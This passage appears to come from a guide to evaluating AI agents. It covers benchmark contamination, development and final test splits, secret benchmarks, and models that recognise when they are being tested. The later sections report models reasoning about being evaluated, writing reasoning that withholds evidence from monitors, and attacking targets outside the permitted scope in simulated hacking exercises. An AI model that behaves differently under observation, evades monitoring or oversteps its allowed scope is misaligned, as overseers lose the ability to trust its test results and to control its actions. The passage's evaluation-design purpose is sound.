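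The researchers then removed the flagged tasks from the results of leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and a version that covers more programming languages. On medium-difficulty tasks, the success rates of the top ten entries fell by more than 20% of their original value. The loss shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, a change the researchers attribute to better generalisation. The size of these losses is uncertain because the remaining tasks involve code that was later changed or was new at the cut-off, and such tasks may be harder for other reasons.

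A simpler check compares an agent's successful solutions with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark built on public repositories, found much less similarity than copying from memory would produce. But low similarity doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write different code. *SWE Atlas* also searched the agents' tool calls for attempts to look up solutions. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 4.7, screening three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged problems out of its headline results.

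### Limiting runs on the final test

The usual way to protect against repeated tuning is to divide the held-out tasks into a development set and a final set. The team runs the development set as often as it likes, reads every transcript and adjusts the prompt. It runs the final set only when it is about to release a version, and doesn't tune on the results.

The refund team could use five of its ten held-out templates for each purpose, but each score would be less precise because it would rest on only 50 tasks. Regression tasks, such as the gift-card complaint, belong in the development set. The developers changed the prompt to pass that task, so a pass shows that the repair still works, not that the agent can handle other split payments.

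Limiting runs slows the leak of information about the test but doesn't stop it. The amount that leaks depends on what the team sees. In a suite of 100 tasks, a total score has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits of information. A list of which tasks passed carries up to 100 bits, and transcripts carry far more. Public leaderboards can reduce tuning to the test by returning only a total, but developers then can't find out why their agent failed or whether a task was faulty.

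An independent party can also run the final test. After their pilot, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents only training and validation data. A second agent scored the finished work on the hidden test data, and a third audited the records for signs of cheating and flagged no runs. The auditors caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, which makes the clean result more credible. But preparing the tasks took a lot of human work, including two independent reviewers for each task.

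### Secrecy and outside checking

All these precautions make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a benchmark. Outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and SWE-bench because they could read the tasks and verifiers. If a company reports 85% on a private test, nobody else can check whether a third of the tasks are broken or whether the verifier favours the company's own agent.

Terminal-Bench shows a benefit and a drawback of maintaining a benchmark in public. For version 4.0, its maintainers repaired 19 tasks after reports from users and problems in their own leaderboard runs, but they also had to drop two tasks whose solutions had become public.

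A benchmark's developers can publish some tasks and keep private others made from the same templates. They can let outside auditors read the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a hash of each file. When they retire and release the tasks, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that the files haven't changed.

Comparing scores on the two halves can also help detect contamination. Suppose a new model passes 85 of 100 public tasks and 75 of 100 private ones. The gap could be luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 5.6 points, or the private tasks could be harder. The developers can check whether they are harder by running a model that predates the public half's release. If the old model does equally well on both halves and several newer models do better on the public one, contamination is the likely explanation.

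The refund team loses little by keeping its suite secret, because nobody outside the company needs to compare agents on it. Specialists within the company who don't work on the agent can check the answers. The case for giving outsiders at least some access is strong for a public leaderboard, because a hidden fault can mislead everyone who relies on the ranking.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent that has never seen a task or its answer may still detect that it is being tested and not behave as it would in real use. None of the controls above prevents this, and a new private task may look just as artificial as an old public one.

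Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Apollo couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic took the finding as an urgent sign that its own tests needed to be more realistic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader will score, reward or monitor the model, and states that tests in which it occurs "can be treated similarly to contaminated evals". Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial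 evidence about the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend).

The rate was much lower in a more realistic test. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra write a new one, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

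Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested. Stated awareness of the test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might. OpenAI reports that Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol, often leaves out evidence that a monitor would need, and is better at controlling what its reasoning contains. The rates above are therefore probably too low. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview already included sections on unstated awareness, along with a method that inhibits the model's internal representations of it.

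Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In simulated hacking exercises by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the results overstate the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. The institute is still investigating how this belief affects Astra's actions.

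The refund agent might recognise that it is being tested from the tidy database or the unusually cooperative customers. It might then follow the policy more strictly than it would in the real shop, or take less care because no real money is involved. The team can search the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test and compare trials with and without them, but the results are hard to interpret because the most artificial-looking tasks may also be the easiest.

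The developers can get clearer evidence from an experiment. They write two versions of each of 50 tasks, with the same request and correct outcome. One version has the usual clean data, and the other has old orders, duplicate accounts and real customer messages with personal details removed. Suppose the agent mentions a test in 30% of the clean trials and 5% of the realistic ones, and wrongly refunds opened headphones in 4% of the clean trials and 15% of the realistic ones. The clean suite then probably overstates the agent's reliability. The clutter may also make the tasks harder, so the developers should read the failed transcripts to see whether the agent misread the order or understood it and ignored the policy.
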